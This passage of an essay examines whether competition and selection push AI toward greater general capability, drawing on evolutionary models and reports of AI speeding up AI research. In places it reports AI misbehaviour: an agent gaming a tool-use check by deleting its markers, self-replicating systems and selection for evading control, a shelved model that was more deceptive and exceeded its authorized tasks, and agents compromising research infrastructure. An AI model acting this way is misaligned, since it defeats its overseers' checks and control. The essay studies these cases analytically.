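A defender of the ratchet claim can accept all of this and reply that today's cheap model is better than the flagship of a year or two ago. If most work moves to cheap models and those models improve every year, the typical system still becomes more capable. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, took only two months to match GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek also says that V4.1 Flash beats the company's previous flagship on several tests, though DeepSeek made that comparison itself.

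The reply is right about the direction of the average. But developers' upgrades can raise the average even while customers pull it down by switching to cheaper models, as in the earlier example of a general and a narrow system.

Competition causes the loss, but it is also part of the reason developers upgrade their models. DeepSeek could not have taken so much work from its rivals with a model that was cheap but bad. A buyer whose model is already capable enough for a particular job gives developers no reason to improve it at that job, but one cheap model serves many buyers, and the most demanding of them may still influence its design.

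Customers can also receive upgrades they didn't ask for. A company that wants to keep using a two-year-old model may find that the developer has switched it off, which Rijo lists among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. With open-weight models, the customer can keep the old version. Cheap systems might then stay equally capable for years in work that never changes, such as sorting invoices, while their running costs keep falling.

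Cheap models also depend on expensive ones. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and techniques that improve small models often come from research on large ones. If price competition left the leading companies unable to pay for new flagship models, cheap models would probably keep improving for a time as engineers found more efficient ways to train and run them. Eventually their developers would have no better model to copy, and any further gains would have to come from their own research, funded by sales at much lower prices.

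## Human choice, foresight and AI that builds AI

Price competition could leave developers short of money for new flagship models. But the people who run the leading companies want more capable AI for reasons besides revenue, and they can raise money to pursue it for years before customers ask for it. Much of the evidence on the ratchet claim comes from evolution that no one planned, such as the growth of primate brains, so its relevance to AI depends on who selects AI systems and how far ahead they can see.

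### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI could evolve. In the breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem setting, nobody does, and systems spread if they survive and copy themselves in an open environment. A company that tests fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one that fixes the most bugs is a breeder. Tierra was a small ecosystem, although Ray could have switched it off at any time.

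In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated AI and AI that has "gone feral". They were answering Hendrycks, who expects selection to make AIs selfish. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but those conditions don't specify who selects or for what. Dog breeding meets them too, and a breeder who picks the gentlest puppies ends up with gentle dogs.

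The first premise of the ratchet argument, that AI systems vary and some succeed more than others, has the same limitation. It is true, but it would also be true in a market where products were getting worse.

Boudry and Friederich note that engineers, unlike textbook evolution, can replace a whole design at once, partly foresee what a change will do, and borrow ideas from rival companies. Some of the biological evidence therefore applies poorly to AI. Animals can't easily evolve an eye in three parts if the first two are useless, but a company can fund all three. The evidence that a brain has to be worth the energy it uses applies better, because even a company with perfect foresight has to pay for computing.

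General capability is probably more likely to increase when people choose which AI systems to develop than when the systems reproduce on their own. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes and most of the winning programs in Tierra became shorter when only reproduction counted. AI developers, by contrast, choose systems partly by their scores on tests of reasoning. If AI systems began to reproduce on their own, the ability to copy themselves using few resources might matter more than general ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, any imperfect control selects for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Attempts to remove self-reproducing AI systems could therefore make them better at hiding while their other abilities declined.

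Freely downloadable models fall somewhere between the two settings. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when models are easy to copy and modify, so many people are selecting that the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often choosing without much thought, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog, so Boudry thinks that varied users make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. By the same reasoning, they also make convergence on one general type less likely.

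Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, and whether it can produce new variants. They would also check for pressures that favor some variants and for access to outside resources such as cloud computing. An ordinary chatbot does not meet the first criterion, because people start every new copy.

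### Whether breeders stay in control

The two sides continued their dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Boudry had written that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution, and they replied.

They had already objected to the comparison with livestock. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur color or the taste of their milk, which don't help an animal escape, but developers are breeding AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak reassurance about general systems because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it.

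In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that people can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is probably true but notes that breeders worked the same way for millennia, without knowing about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Selecting AIs by test results improves whatever the tests measure, so it raises general capability only as far as the tests measure it.

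The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability but think it could allow an ecosystem to start. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AIs hunting the feral ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon an ecosystem could form and how much harm it would do, and neither claims that AI has already escaped human control over its breeding.

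### Inherited learning and directed search

AI developers design better variants, increasingly with help from AI systems, whereas animal breeders mostly wait for them to arise by chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much such design speeds up adaptation.

In their model, the world is in one of two states each generation, and each individual bets on one of them. Those that bet correctly have *m* offspring and the others have none. Suppose the first state occurs with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of a lineage bets on it. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*. (If every member bet on the likelier state, the lineage would die out the first time the other state occurred.) For any other *f*, the lineage loses some growth. Measured as the average reduction in the logarithm of its growth factor, the loss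 is:

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Lo and Zhao call this "growth regret". They then change *p* permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage in which 40% still bet on the first state now has a growth regret of 0.081, so it typically grows about 8% more slowly per generation than one in which 60% do. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage with the better behavior.

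Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behavior, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one. The population's regret takes about 145 generations to fall to 1% of its initial value.

Under Lamarckian evolution, named after a naturalist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire, the common lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit what it has learned. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap, the same reduction takes 22 generations, because about a tenth of the gap is then left (0.9²² ≈ 0.1) and regret shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

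Under agent-directed evolution, the lineage also tests variants of itself and keeps the best one before learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. The reduction takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Each additional variant helps less, because even the best one can't close more than half the gap.

The contrast may be smaller in practice. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so the Darwinian population can't produce new carriers of the better behavior, and they assume that learning always moves in the right direction. The advantage also depends on how fast the lineage learns. If each generation closed less than about 8% of the gap, natural selection alone would lead to faster adaptation in the long run.

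The model has a fixed optimum, which is a more important limit for the ratchet claim. Once the population's behavior matches the environment, it has nothing left to gain. Inherited learning and directed search could therefore bring AI systems sooner to the level *c*\* at which more capability stops being a net advantage, but they wouldn't by themselves raise that level.

Trying more variants can also bring a lineage to the wrong behavior sooner. Suppose whoever evaluates the variants is aiming for 55% instead of 60%. The searching lineage then settles at 55%, however many variants it tries. Its remaining regret is about 0.005, so the rare lineage with the right behavior would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up. Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the check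 relied on.

### A model that helps build the next one

An AI model can help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs, whereas an animal's brain can't design a better brain for the animal's offspring. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research, close to Anthropic's rate of spending on research computing in early 2026. A model that makes this research 5% more productive is worth $1 billion a year to the developer, even if no customer pays for it.

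The use of AI to build AI is the best argument for the ratchet claim. Developers still benefit from greater capability even when customers are satisfied with the models they have. This use also favors general capability, because AI research combines programming, mathematics, planning and writing.

Developers are also deliberately trying to automate AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

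Whether such help makes progress faster and faster depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each new one requires 1.2 times as much work as the last. The second improvement then takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. If each instead requires 1.8 times as much work as the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

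In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### What the developers' own data show

Cotra was responding to a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

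The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

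OpenAI's agents are doing a lot of research work, but unevenly. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed human help at least once, and they did very little high-level planning. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

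Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of tasks AI agents complete. If agents did half of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. He also warns that researchers who rely on similar models may develop similar ideas. If so, automating research could reduce the variation that selection works on.

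Real work also seems to be harder for AI than tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organizational investment.

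However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. AI may be doing much of the work needed to keep progress steady as problems get harder, or its contribution may have grown between them.

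The ratchet claim requires only that progress continue, not that it accelerate, and even Google DeepMind's steady index was rising. Acceleration matters because it would mean the benefit of capability was growing along with capability. If the benefit isn't growing, the rising cost of the next improvement could still exceed it.

### Developers who stop

People who deliberately advance AI capability can also hold it back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

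OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level at the time. According to Aghion and colleagues' theory, that is when a firm has the strongest reason to pull ahead, but OpenAI gave up the release anyway. The interruption was short and ended when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Stopping work on one model also doesn't necessarily stop a company's work. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, computing use by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analyzed, while use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Customers and investors might similarly move to a rival if one company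 stopped and the others didn't.

That may be why most 2026 proposals to slow AI development asked for joint action or laws. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

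Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This would delay the gains from self-improvement that make the case for a ratchet so strong. Amodei doesn't support a general pause. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they regulate.

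In a different proposal on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that developers could easily game this measure. He also expects the measure to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which improves abilities it largely misses. If Kaplan is right, a limit on one measure would redirect competition without slowing it much.

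### What competition adds

Some of the rise in capability would probably happen without competition. OpenAI gives several reasons for automating research that have nothing to do with rivals, such as making advanced AI cheaper and finding ways to keep it under control. A single company with the same aims and enough money might also try to automate research. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's high score to resources, though Google may have provided them partly because of rivalry.

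However, rivals clearly influence what developers do. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The calls for joint limits also suggest that companies find it hard to slow down alone, although their leaders may instead distrust other companies to develop AI safely.

Competition seems to explain why AI development is fast and hard to stop better than it explains why companies are pursuing general capability. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer as airlines competed hard, because passengers and regulators cared about safety. The leading AI companies compete to build general systems partly because their founders and funders want them to exist. If investors lost interest in that goal, the companies might compete just as hard to sell the cheapest adequate assistant.
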